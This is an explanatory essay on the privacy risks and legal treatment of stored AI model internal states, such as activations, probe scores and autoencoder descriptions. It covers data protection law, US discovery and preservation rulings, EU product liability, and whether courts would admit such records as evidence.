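Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can disclose a conversation without any attack. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences from the input, so an archive of them would contain parts of the transcript. The descriptions also revealed users' gender or occupation when the model could infer it from context. The essay writers in Bazzani and Mossing's experiments had nine native languages, and a readout that identifies someone's native language is also a clue to their ethnic origin.

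Much of this information is available from the text alone. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, then had a language model guess each person's country, gender and age group from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. The first 5% of a person's history was usually enough to guess country and gender.

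Probes for user traits may reveal little more than the wording of a conversation does. In *How High Is 0.6?*, a classifier that saw only the wording did almost as well as the probes, though the conversations were role-played, which may have made the traits unusually obvious. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained probes to predict users' demographic groups, and the probes generally beat simple guessing only in some of the model's later layers.

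The main additional risk is that a readout turns a possible inference into a stored record. If a log contains the entry "stressed: 0.71", an employee can list every stressed user with one search, without reading or analysing any conversations. Wrong guesses are stored too. Zaman and Garimella's model misclassified half the women as men, often because they discussed technical subjects, and correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model treated an English-speaking user as Russian in a conversation that involved suicide and self-harm. It still replied in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". A log of NLA descriptions would have recorded a poorly founded guess about the user's origins alongside highly sensitive information.

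### How much a few scores disclose

Storing only probe scores discloses much less text, but how much depends on the number of scores the company keeps. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 17 bits. Twenty scores of two bytes each take up 320 bits per token. They hold far less information than that, because many are close to zero and some measure similar things, but it might still be enough to narrow down the token. Someone with the model and the probes could try the same method as before, comparing scores instead of activations. No published tests of this seem to exist, so a company should not assume that detailed scores for every token are anonymous.

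Nobody can reconstruct a user's words from one rounded score for a whole conversation, because countless conversations would produce the same score. But the score can still disclose the most sensitive thing about the conversation. For example, an employer or insurer might be more interested in a record of "user in distress: 0.93" than in what the user wrote.

#### The UPS cockpit audio

Derived data can reveal more than its publisher intended, as an aviation case shows. UPS flight 2976 crashed shortly after take-off from Louisville in 2025, killing 15 people, including the three pilots. Investigators heard an unexplained ringing on the cockpit recording and made spectrograms, images that show the strength of each frequency at each moment. The NTSB is not allowed to release cockpit audio, but it put these images in its public files.

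In May 2026 Scott Manley, an engineer and YouTuber, suggested that the images might be enough to rebuild the sound. John McElhone, who runs a small electrical turbine company and says he knows nothing about audio, did so in about ten minutes with AI coding tools, according to Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026). He kept his version offline, but other people published theirs. NTSB's *Docket Status* calls the results approximations. The agency closed public access to all its investigation files, then reopened most of them, but 41 were still under review at the end of May.

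The parallel with activations is close. The NTSB protected the recording but published something derived from it that looked harmless. McElhone pointed out that a programmer could have recovered the recording by hand, only much more slowly, so AI mainly made an existing method easy to use. A company that stores activations for years has to consider the tools people will have by the end of that period, not just today's. A single score is different because it contains far too little information for anyone to rebuild a conversation from it.

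### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. A company can normally link an internal-state record to a user's account, so the record is personal data even if nobody can recover the user's text from it. Text recovery matters if the company deletes the link and claims that the remaining activations are anonymous. Under the GDPR, they are anonymous only if nobody could still identify the user by means reasonably likely to be used. If the user typed their name or address, running a text-recovery method on the company's own model could be enough to identify them.

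Regulators have instead concentrated on whether a model's weights contain personal data from its training. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that they do not, because training transforms the data into abstract mathematical representations. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, was more cautious. It said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that Hamburg's argument does not cover activations, which they call "the prompt in disguise". They want companies to protect activations as they would prompts. The high recovery rates support this view. Activations would also fail the Board's test if a regulator applied it to them, at least when whoever holds them also has the model.

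The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, including health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, but treats gender, occupation and income as ordinary personal data. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the extra protection also covers data that reveal special-category information indirectly. In 2024 it treated online orders for non-prescription medicines as health data, even though a customer might be buying them for someone else. A probe's uncertain guess about a user's health would therefore probably count as health data too.

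#### A distress score kept for five years

Suppose a company offers its chatbot in the EU and calculates a "user in distress" score for every conversation, so it can show a helpline number when the score is high. It keeps the scores with users' account numbers for five years. The scores probably count as health data, so the company would need one of the GDPR's specific exceptions to process them, most likely the user's explicit consent.

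The helpline purpose justifies keeping a score for minutes, or perhaps days if staff check how well the system works. To use the scores later for advertising, the company would need a separate justification, probably including fresh consent. The GDPR allows companies to process health data when necessary for legal claims, but this is a weak reason for keeping everyone's scores for five years when hardly any users will ever bring a claim.

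Long storage also makes the record less accurate as a description of the person. Consider a user who is never in distress and has one conversation a week, or 260 in five years. If the probe wrongly flags 1% of such conversations, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

$$1 - 0.99^{260} \approx 93\%$$

Almost every regular user would therefore end up with a record of distress.

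Under the GDPR, the user can ask for a copy of the scores, and the company normally has a month to provide it in an intelligible form. A score of 0.93 would need an explanation, and a printout of 4,096 numbers would be barely intelligible. If the GDPR applied to the Tylenol company, the man could use this right to see his scores before deciding whether to sue.

A user can also demand erasure once the company no longer needs the data or the user withdraws consent, though the company may keep what it needs for a legal claim. If the company is about to delete data that the user needs for a claim, Article 18 lets the user insist that the company keep it and stop using it for most other purposes. The company can then preserve evidence about a disputed conversation without keeping everyone's data for five years.

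### What each safeguard gives up

Keeping only scores, preferably one rounded score per conversation, prevents people from recovering the text. But it limits an expert to questions the company chose in advance. A single score also doesn't show which part of the conversation raised it, so a high "dangerous dose" score might reflect the man's question or the chatbot's answer.

Deleting everything after a short period, such as 30 days, limits what a thief or a curious employee can find. This works when people notice an incident and act quickly, but the man might learn within days that his liver was failing and not see a lawyer for months. The company could reduce this problem by preserving the record as soon as anyone complains, but some people will not connect the harm to the chatbot before the record is deleted.

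Encrypted records remain usable as evidence unless somebody loses the key. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) reports that live services almost always store and move their cached internal states unencrypted, because encrypting gigabytes of data would slow replies too much. An archive doesn't have to be that fast. The company could split the key between itself, an outside custodian and the user, so that any two of them could open the record. The company could not then browse the archive alone, and the user and the custodian could open it without the company. However, the company and the custodian could also open it without the user. Requiring the user's part every time would prevent this, but the user could then block access to a record that helped the company.

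Supervised access lets experts examine sensitive records without taking copies away. The NTSB analyses cockpit recordings in soundproofed rooms at its headquarters. The published spectrograms came from an investigation that kept the audio itself under tight control, so supervisors also have to check every chart and file that leaves the room. Experts lose some independence, since they may be unable to use their own tools or repeat the analysis later. Supervised access may still be the only acceptable way to measure a probe's errors on conversations like the man's, because those conversations belong to other users who have no part in the lawsuit.

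Replaying a conversation avoids creating an archive of activations, but it requires the company to keep the full transcript, which anyone with access can read. Replay therefore improves privacy only if the company would have kept the transcript anyway. The expert also loses the original activations, and a conversation the user has deleted can't be replayed unless a court has ordered the company to keep deleted conversations, as one did with ChatGPT in 2025. A fingerprint of the activations would let the expert check the replay, but anyone with the fingerprint and the model could also use it to test a guess about what the user wrote. When a user asks for a conversation to be erased, the company should therefore delete the fingerprint too, or at least the part that could be used to test a guess.

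## Who must keep internal records and who can demand them

Data protection law pushes a company to delete what it records about users, but a lawsuit can require it to keep the same data and hand it over. No US court seems to have decided whether that requirement covers a model's activations. The closest precedents concern other data that machines create and quickly discard.

### Whether fleeting numbers count as documents

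Rule 34 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets each side in a lawsuit demand documents and "electronically stored information" from the other. A model's activations may exist for only milliseconds, so a company could argue that it never stored them.

TorrentSpy, a search engine for shared files, made a similar argument when film studios sued it for copyright infringement. The site kept no log of its users' requests, but each request stayed in the server's working memory for up to six hours. In *Columbia Pictures, Inc. v. Bunnell* (2007), District Judge Florence-Marie Cooper held that this data was stored, however briefly. The drafters of Rule 34 meant it to cover any medium from which someone can obtain information, and TorrentSpy could copy the data out of memory. By that reasoning, activations are stored too, since existing software can copy them off the chip while a model is running.

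Cooper limited the ruling to these defendants, and it applied only after a court order and only because the studios had no other reasonable way to get the data. TorrentSpy had to record the files requested, the times, and users' addresses in masked form. The magistrate judge who issued the original order had declined to punish the site for data it had already lost, according to LLRX's *E-Discovery Update* (2007). A similar order would not help the man in the Tylenol case, because his activations disappeared before he complained.

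Three years earlier, in its *Memorandum and Order* (2004) in *Convolve v. Compaq*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York had refused Convolve's request to penalise the disk-drive maker Seagate for not saving oscilloscope waveforms. A Seagate engineer tuned drives by watching the waveforms, changing a setting and looking again. The court reasoned that saving each one would have taken "heroic efforts" and that Seagate had never had a business reason to keep them. It contrasted the waveforms with emails, which normally stay on file until somebody deletes them. The waveforms were also barely relevant to the claims.

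The two decisions are compatible. A company does not have to save activations in case somebody sues, but a court can order it to start saving them. *Convolve* also protects a company less once it has its own use for the data. If a developer stores probe scores to monitor its models, those scores are more like Seagate's emails than its waveforms.

ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026), a set of debating exercises for lawyers, includes the proposition that a prompt is a document but an embedding (a list of numbers that represents text) is not. Rule 34 gives this little support, because it covers data compilations and requires the party producing them to translate them into a usable form if necessary. Activations are therefore not exempt just because they are hard to read.

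### Relevance, control and loss

Under Rule 26, a party can obtain material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. To decide proportionality, the judge considers the importance of the issues, the amount at stake, each side's access to the information, their resources, how much the material would help resolve the dispute, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the benefit. A request for the internal records of one conversation that led to a man's liver failure could be proportional, particularly because only the company has access to them. A request for every user's records would probably be disproportionate.

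The records must also be in the other side's possession, custody or control. Shortly before a hearing, TorrentSpy began routing requests through an outside service, so the data no longer reached its own servers. Cooper upheld the finding that TorrentSpy still controlled the data because it could switch the routing back at any time. A business that rents a closed model from a developer has no similar way to get the model's internal records. If such a business ran the Tylenol chatbot, the man would probably have to subpoena the developer, and courts protect outsiders to a lawsuit more than they protect defendants.

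The duty to preserve evidence begins when a party knows, or should know, that the evidence may be relevant to future litigation. For the Tylenol company, that would be no later than the man's complaint. From then on it should keep any probe scores and everything needed for a replay.

Rule 37(e) governs the loss of electronic information that a party should have kept. A court can act only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the information and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to repair the harm. The harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to presume that the lost material was unfavourable, require proof that the party intended to deprive the other side of it.

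Under this rule, a company may face no penalty in court for losing the original activations if an expert can recompute them closely enough by replaying the transcript through the model. But if the company deletes the weights or the transcript after the complaint, nobody can replace the lost activations. In practice, the company's duty is mainly to preserve the weights and the transcript.

Losing evidence does not by itself prove carelessness. ACEDS's *Why Every Litigator Should Read Staggers v. Medtronic* describes a decision in which Medtronic's imperfect efforts to preserve evidence were good enough, but warns that the decision protects only parties that can document what they did. In the TorrentSpy case, by contrast, the court later found that the operators had deliberately destroyed evidence, entered judgment against them without a trial, and awarded the studios about $111 million.

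### Whether a court can order a replay

Discovery traditionally requires people to hand over what they already have, not create something new. TorrentSpy's operators argued in their *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Defendants' Motion for Review* that the logs would exist only if the court forced them to create the records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported them, arguing in *Public Interest Groups Urge Court to Block Radical Expansion of Discovery Rules* that no court would make a company record its telephone calls for a lawsuit.

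Cooper could answer that the data already existed in the server's memory. A court ordering a replay could not give that answer, because the original activations are gone and the replay would create new ones at the court's request.

The man's lawyer has a better argument under Rule 34, which lets a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" what the other side holds. The company still has the weights and the transcript, and running the transcript through the model is a test of existing material, much as an engineer might test a car's brakes after a crash. This argument seems sound, but it does not entitle the man's expert to use the company's servers directly. In *Convolve*, the court refused direct access to Compaq's drives and databases because there was no evidence of widespread destruction or withholding. A judge might instead have the company's engineers run an agreed set of replays while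 the man's expert watches.

### The ChatGPT preservation order

In the best-known dispute over AI records, The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and want the text of users' conversations as evidence that ChatGPT reproduces their articles. They alleged that OpenAI had been deleting a significant share of these conversations since December 2023, when the Times sued.

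In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May she still had no satisfactory answer, and she ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where users or privacy laws required deletion (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The next day OpenAI (2025) objected that the order would make it break commitments to hundreds of millions of people.

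OpenAI also argued that the deleted conversations would add nothing to the tens of billions it already had. This is true only if the deleted conversations resemble the rest. Wang had suggested that they might not, because a user who had found a way round the Times's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and ask OpenAI to erase the evidence. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June and called this kind of inference permissible, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

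A proposed order filed that month in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* (2025) would have settled the point by having the two sides compare a test sample of chats with a control sample. The preservation order would have lapsed if the news organisations found no material difference. Instead, the two sides reached a deal in October. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to preserve data as of 26 September. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and had to go on preserving outputs from certain agreed accounts.

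The parties then disputed what OpenAI had to produce. The news organisations had asked for 120 million chats, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million. It later proposed to produce only the chats in that sample that matched search terms. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

None of these orders mentions activations, but plaintiffs in a class action who needed them could plausibly start with a sample of that size. If the chats averaged 1,000 tokens and came from the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example, replaying all 20 million would cost about $5,800 in chip time. Storing an activation from every layer for six months would cost about $3.4 million. A judge applying Rule 26 would therefore have good reason to order probe scores or other readouts computed during the replay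 rather than a copy of the activations.

Wang worried that the missing chats differed from the surviving ones in exactly the way that mattered. If a company saves internal states only when a detector flags a run, the unflagged runs could easily differ from the saved ones in a way that matters too.

### Whether other access would do

Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, examine how companies and governments resist requests for evidence about automated systems. They describe how the person suing has to explain why the evidence is necessary, but often can't do so without seeing it. The man in the Tylenol case would have to argue that the chatbot's activations contain something useful before anyone had looked at them.

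Cen and colleagues' clearest examples involve TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, a California court refused a defendant access to the source code, partly because published descriptions and validation studies were available. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey court ordered access, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies. The defence could also point to a similar program, FST, whose code had become available through an order in another case. An audit had found that FST excluded some data without its documentation saying so, and the omission turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of the 24 TrueAllele disputes that Cen and colleagues found.

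They respond to this problem by proposing that one kind of access can often substitute for another. Someone without access to a model's internals might learn as much from user logs and from sending the model a great many questions, given permission and enough computing power. This is persuasive when the dispute is about behaviour, and experiments of this kind did most to correct Anthropic's account of Mythos 5. It is less persuasive if the man's lawyer needs to show that the model registered the danger, because questions alone cannot settle that.

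#### The three-part test

Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test to help judges decide such requests. In the first step, the judge compares what each side has. The request fails if the person suing can already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the company has.

In the second step, the judge works out the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the legal claim. This is the baseline. The request passes if

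$$\frac{\text{benefit of requested access}}{\text{risk of requested access}} \ge \frac{\text{benefit of baseline access}}{\text{risk of baseline access}}$$

Risk means the harm that disclosure could do to the company, weighted by its likelihood. In the third step, the company can offer an alternative, but only if it is just as useful for what the other side wants to prove and has at least as good a ratio. It can even accept an adverse inference, which lets the judge or jury assume that the missing evidence was unfavorable to the company.

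The man's request could fail at the first step in two ways. If he claims only that the advice was dangerous and a safer chatbot was feasible, the transcript and some re-runs may be enough to prove it. If he claims that the model registered the danger, the company can reply that no validated tool could prove it. His request is strongest if the company raises the model's internal state, for example by arguing that the model could not have recognised the overdose, and if his expert has a tested method for checking.

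Suppose he gets through. The baseline might be permission to send questions to the same version of the chatbot, with the company's original instructions. The figures below are invented.

| Access | Benefit | Risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: questions to the original chatbot | $100,000 | $10,000 | 10 |
| Supervised replay, with probes and changes to activations | $240,000 | $20,000 | 12 |
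| A copy of the weights | $2 million | $5 million (a 1% chance of a $500 million leak) | 0.4 |

The supervised replay passes and the copy of the weights fails, which seems right, but the result depends heavily on how the judge measures benefit. Cen and colleagues define benefit as what the person suing would have to spend to obtain equivalent access independently. If training a comparable model would cost $100 million, the ratio for the weights rises to 20 and that request ranks above the other two, although Cen and colleagues expect requests for weights to fail. Replacement cost is a poor guide to something's value as evidence, and an even worse one for activations, because nobody without the original weights can recompute them at any price.

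The test is still a useful checklist, and an older case suggests how to get the missing numbers. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment dispute, the judge had to decide whether a bank should restore old emails from backup tapes. She first had it restore a small sample to find out how useful the emails were, and later made the employee pay part of the cost of restoring the rest. A judge in the Tylenol case could likewise order a few replays before deciding whether to order a full examination.

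### The EU's Product Liability Directive

European courts have generally given people limited power to demand documents from an opponent. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expands that power for products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A chatbot launched earlier stays under the old rules, though a substantial update can bring it under the new ones.

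Someone who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim for compensation plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. If the company does not disclose it, the court presumes the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect, or a causal link between the defect and the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the person suing shows that the defect or link is likely. According to the Directive's preamble, that person does not have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof is difficult.

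Stored probe scores would clearly be evidence at the company's disposal, but activations it never saved would not, so the Directive doesn't punish a company for failing to record them. It is less clear whether a replay counts. The preamble extends disclosure to documents a company has to create by compiling or classifying available evidence. Running a model again is more than compiling, but a court could reasonably decide that a company with the weights and the transcript has the means to produce the evidence.

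EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025. In a country that misses the deadline, the man could not normally rely on the Directive itself against a private company, but national judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

### Trade secrets and the incentive not to record

A company that is asked for internal records will probably object that they are trade secrets. The objection is strong for a copy of the weights, weaker for a probe and its training data, and very weak for a single score from the man's conversation. US judges can restrict sensitive material to outside lawyers and experts, and the Directive requires European courts to protect trade secrets during disclosure. Trade secrecy can therefore be a reason to put conditions on access without being a reason to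 refuse it.

Requiring experts to work on machines a company provides can put their results at risk. OpenAI gave the news organisations two virtual machines on which to search its training data. The organisations' lawyers and experts had spent over 150 hours searching when the programs and search results on one machine disappeared. The news organisations said OpenAI's engineers had deleted them, while OpenAI blamed improper handling of the machine. An expert who replays a conversation on a company's servers should be able to save the results somewhere the company doesn't control.

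The main burden of replaying one conversation is the engineers' time, especially if the company has retired the model and its software. Computing costs would rarely be a good reason to refuse. Companies can reduce the burden on engineers by keeping old versions in working order, but this also makes it easier for people to demand replays.

The same problem affects recording in general. A stored score of 0.91 for "dangerous dose" would suggest that the company had a warning and ignored it. Without the score, the man's lawyer has only the text. One of the essays in ComplexDiscovery argues that the people who choose how long to keep logs have often been briefed on what discovery costs, so a log is shaped from the start by its operator's defence. In the exercise, a fictional tutor rejects the suggestion of bad motives but accepts that somebody designed the log, and concludes that discovery has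 to cover the design. In the Tylenol case, this would mean asking for the scores, the company's retention policy and the reasons it gave for discarding scores.

US law does little to counter this incentive before a dispute begins. *Convolve* protects a company that never had a reason to keep fleeting data, and Rule 37(e) applies only to information the company had a duty to preserve. In *Mehrara v. Canada*, a challenge to a visa refusal, immigration authorities were already deleting the relevant spreadsheets daily, and the applicant never saw them.

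Replay reduces the protection the company gets from not keeping internal records, because the man's expert may be able to recompute what it chose not to save. To prevent this, the company would have to discard transcripts or old weights quickly, but it has other reasons to keep both, such as fixing faults and investigating misuse. Under the Directive, a company without records may also find it harder to rebut a presumption of defect. A low score could help the company if it can show that the probe works.

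## Whether a court would admit the record, and what it could prove

A lawyer who obtains an internal-state record still has to persuade a judge to let the jury see it, and the judge's decision depends largely on what the lawyer wants the record to prove. A score that is too unreliable to show what a model computed may still be good evidence that the company received a warning.

The Tylenol case involves a single reply, which gave the company no time to react. Suppose instead that a woman talks to a chatbot most evenings for six weeks and then dies by suicide. After each conversation, a probe on the model's activations produces a score labelled "user at risk". The chatbot shows a helpline number whenever the score passes 0.80, which happens in 31 of her 44 conversations and at least once every week. Software also sends the company's safety team a weekly list of accounts with repeated high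 scores. Her brother sues in a US federal court for negligence and defective design, and obtains the scores in discovery.

### Relevance and authentication

Under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. The 31 high scores easily meet this standard as evidence that the company had a warning. The scores' relevance is less certain if the brother claims that the model itself recognised the danger, because a probe trained on labelled messages may not measure recognition.

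The standard for authentication is also low. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the brother says it is. For the output of a computer system, Rule 901(b)(9) lets him describe the system and show that it produces an accurate result. "Accurate" could mean that the software calculated the score correctly, or that the score correctly indicated the woman's risk. An engineer can show that the software correctly calculated 0.86 from a particular conversation, and a hash sealed that night can show that nobody has changed the number since, but neither shows that the woman was at risk.

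Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify such a record in writing instead of testifying, if the other side gets notice and a chance to object. A log that omits the model version invites a challenge, though other evidence may identify the version. ComplexDiscovery's exercises include the debating proposition that output without a recorded model version is unauthenticated, which overstates the legal requirement. In this case the scores came from the company's own servers, so the company would struggle to deny that they are genuine.

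The company might instead claim that the woman's screenshots of her chats are AI fakes. The federal committee that drafts evidence rules has a working draft for such disputes, Rule 901(c). Under that draft, the company would first have to produce evidence of fabrication, and the brother would then have to persuade the judge that the screenshots were more likely genuine than not (Brinsa, 2026, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*). The draft covers only fabrication by generative AI, so it wouldn't apply if an employee typed 0.11 over a score of 0.91.

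### Hearsay

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Rule 801 counts only a person's statements, so courts generally hold that a machine's output is not hearsay. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), a federal appeals court treated data from instruments that tested a driver's blood as the machines' output, not the technicians' statements. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), another appeals court reached the same conclusion about coordinates Google Earth generated automatically, but said that a label typed by a person would be hearsay.

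The company's log contains both kinds of material. Software calculated the 0.86, but engineers wrote the label "user at risk", and a member of the safety team may have added "probably writing fiction, no action". The brother can use that note because Rule 801(d)(2) excludes an opponent's own statements from hearsay, including those its employees make about their work. To use the note in its defence, the company needs an exception such as Rule 803(6), which covers records a business routinely makes at about the time of the events, unless the other side shows they are untrustworthy. A note written during the weekly review might qualify, but an explanation that staff wrote after the brother sued probably would not.

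A natural language autoencoder (NLA) might produce the entry "user is hinting that she plans to end her life", which resembles a witness's statement although no person made it. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises a proposal by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Courts could then use the existing hearsay exceptions to decide which AI statements to admit. Bellin's main concern is ordinary witnesses who repeat an AI's output, such as a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

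The drafting committee is sceptical of using hearsay rules in this way. Its chair, Furman (2026), explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin's change would matter little to a claim about notice. If the brother offers a warning only to show that the company received it, and not to prove that what it says is true, it isn't hearsay, whoever or whatever produced it.

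### Expert reliability

If the brother wants the jury to accept that the scores were right, he will normally need an expert. Rule 702 requires the expert's evidence to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. The side offering the expert must show that the evidence more likely than not meets these requirements. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested several factors for judging a method, and a company's probe does well on some of them and poorly on others.

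| *Daubert* factor | How the "user at risk" probe does |
|---|---|
| Can experts test the method, and have they? | They can, by replay, if they have access to the model |
| Has it been through peer review and publication? | Published research covers probes in general, but probably not this one |
| Is the error rate known? | On test conversations, which may differ from hers |
| Do specialists generally accept it? | For screening traffic, increasingly; for establishing what a model believed, no |

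Judges don't have to require evidence to meet every factor. MagLaw's *AI Takes the Stand*, an article for defence lawyers, describes *United States v. Sterlingov* (2024), a money-laundering case in which the government's expert traced cryptocurrency payments with proprietary software. The judge admitted the analysis although nobody had compiled an error rate for the software. Appeals courts have also accepted programs that interpret mixed DNA samples, partly because experts could compare one program's results with another's. An outside expert could make a similar comparison by training a second probe, but only with access to the model's activations.

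In the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency lender Celsius, an expert had AI write a valuation report in 72 hours that would have taken a person more than 1,000 hours. The report did not cite the underlying facts or data, and the expert had not reviewed the source material. The judge excluded the report but let the expert testify. An expert who ran an NLA over the woman's six weeks of conversations and submitted the descriptions without checking them would make the same mistake.

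### A brain scan offered as a lie detector

*United States v. Semrau* (2012) is the closest precedent for reading an internal state in court. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist accused of defrauding public health insurers, wanted to show that he had not intended to cheat them. His expert, Steven Laken, ran a company that sold lie detection using functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain. Laken scanned Semrau while he answered questions about the billing. One scan supported Semrau, but another suggested deception. Laken blamed fatigue and did a repeat scan, which supported Semrau.

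The trial court excluded the evidence, and the Sixth Circuit agreed. Laken could cite laboratory accuracy of 86 to 97%, though it had fallen to 71% in one study. But nobody knew the error rate for a person facing prison rather than a volunteer told to lie about a staged theft. Semrau was also older than the people in those studies. The courts were also concerned about unfairness, because the prosecution had not known about the scans beforehand and Laken could not say whether Semrau had answered any particular question truthfully, only that he had been truthful overall.

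The same objections apply to a probe tested only on staged examples, to a noisy reading that an expert repeats until it supports the client, and to a single score for a whole conversation. But Laken could only scan Semrau's brain years after the billing, while an expert can replay the disputed conversation through the model and let the other side repeat every test. *Semrau* is therefore a strong precedent against an untested readout, but a weaker one against a readout that both sides have tested on the disputed conversation.

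### Access to the instrument

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey appeals court gave the defence access to TrueAllele's source code before the trial judge had decided whether the program was reliable, because the defence needed the code to take part properly in that decision. The court told judges to consider whether the request had a rational basis, how specific it was, and how they could protect the company's intellectual property. TrueAllele's developer had argued that reading the program's 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years, but the court was not persuaded that this was a reason to refuse access.

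The same reasoning favours access to the company's probe, but source code would not be enough. The code for a linear probe fits on a page. The brother's expert would need the probe's weights, its training examples and test results, and a way to run the model.

English law shows what can happen when courts start from the opposite assumption, that a computer works unless there is evidence that it does not. Until 2000, prosecutors had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to the earlier presumption. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people who ran local post offices were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting, in cases that relied on the Post Office's accounting system, Horizon.

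The accused usually had no such evidence. Fujitsu, which built Horizon, kept logs of known errors that the defendants did not have. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on replacing the presumption in criminal cases. The ministry distinguished evidence that software generates from ordinary digital material such as text messages. A stored transcript would probably count as ordinary material, while a probe score would be software-generated evidence.

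US federal courts do not have the same presumption, but a Rule 902(13) certificate could have a similar effect if judges treated it as proof that a system's output was correct. The brother should therefore ask for the probe's error reports as well as its scores, and so should anyone against whom a company offers a low score as evidence.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to experts, but an AI system can produce something like an expert opinion without a human expert. In *Who Cross-Examines the Algorithm?*, Harris (2026) describes giving Anthropic's Claude three security videos of a fatal collision between a car and a pedestrian. Claude estimated the car's speed and stopping distance, and Harris asks whether a lawyer could put those estimates into evidence.

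The drafting committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The version published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. It required this evidence to satisfy Rule 702 if the same evidence from a human witness would have to. The rule exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers.

The committee had voted 8–1 to publish the proposal. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Justice Department objected because it thought Rule 702 already covered the subject and the problem was speculative. Two hearings and more than 70 written comments followed, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). One lawyer argued in *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026) that the proposal started from a false premise, because AI outputs are not testimony and express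 no human opinion. Other critics feared that the proposal would encourage lawyers to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this," according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

In May 2026 the committee settled on a revised draft, which Furman reproduces. It refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft would make Rule 901(b)(9) largely redundant for such evidence, since a system that meets the draft's stricter standard also meets the rule's weaker one. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses that consequence.

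The draft's explanatory note raises several questions that apply directly to internal-state records. It tells judges to consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. They should also ask whether developers validated the system in similar circumstances and whether independent evaluators have had access. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the note says the judge should usually exclude the result unless validation studies show a low error rate. A linear probe is hard to place under this rule because its arithmetic is easy to explain, but nobody may be able to explain why those particular activations indicate risk.

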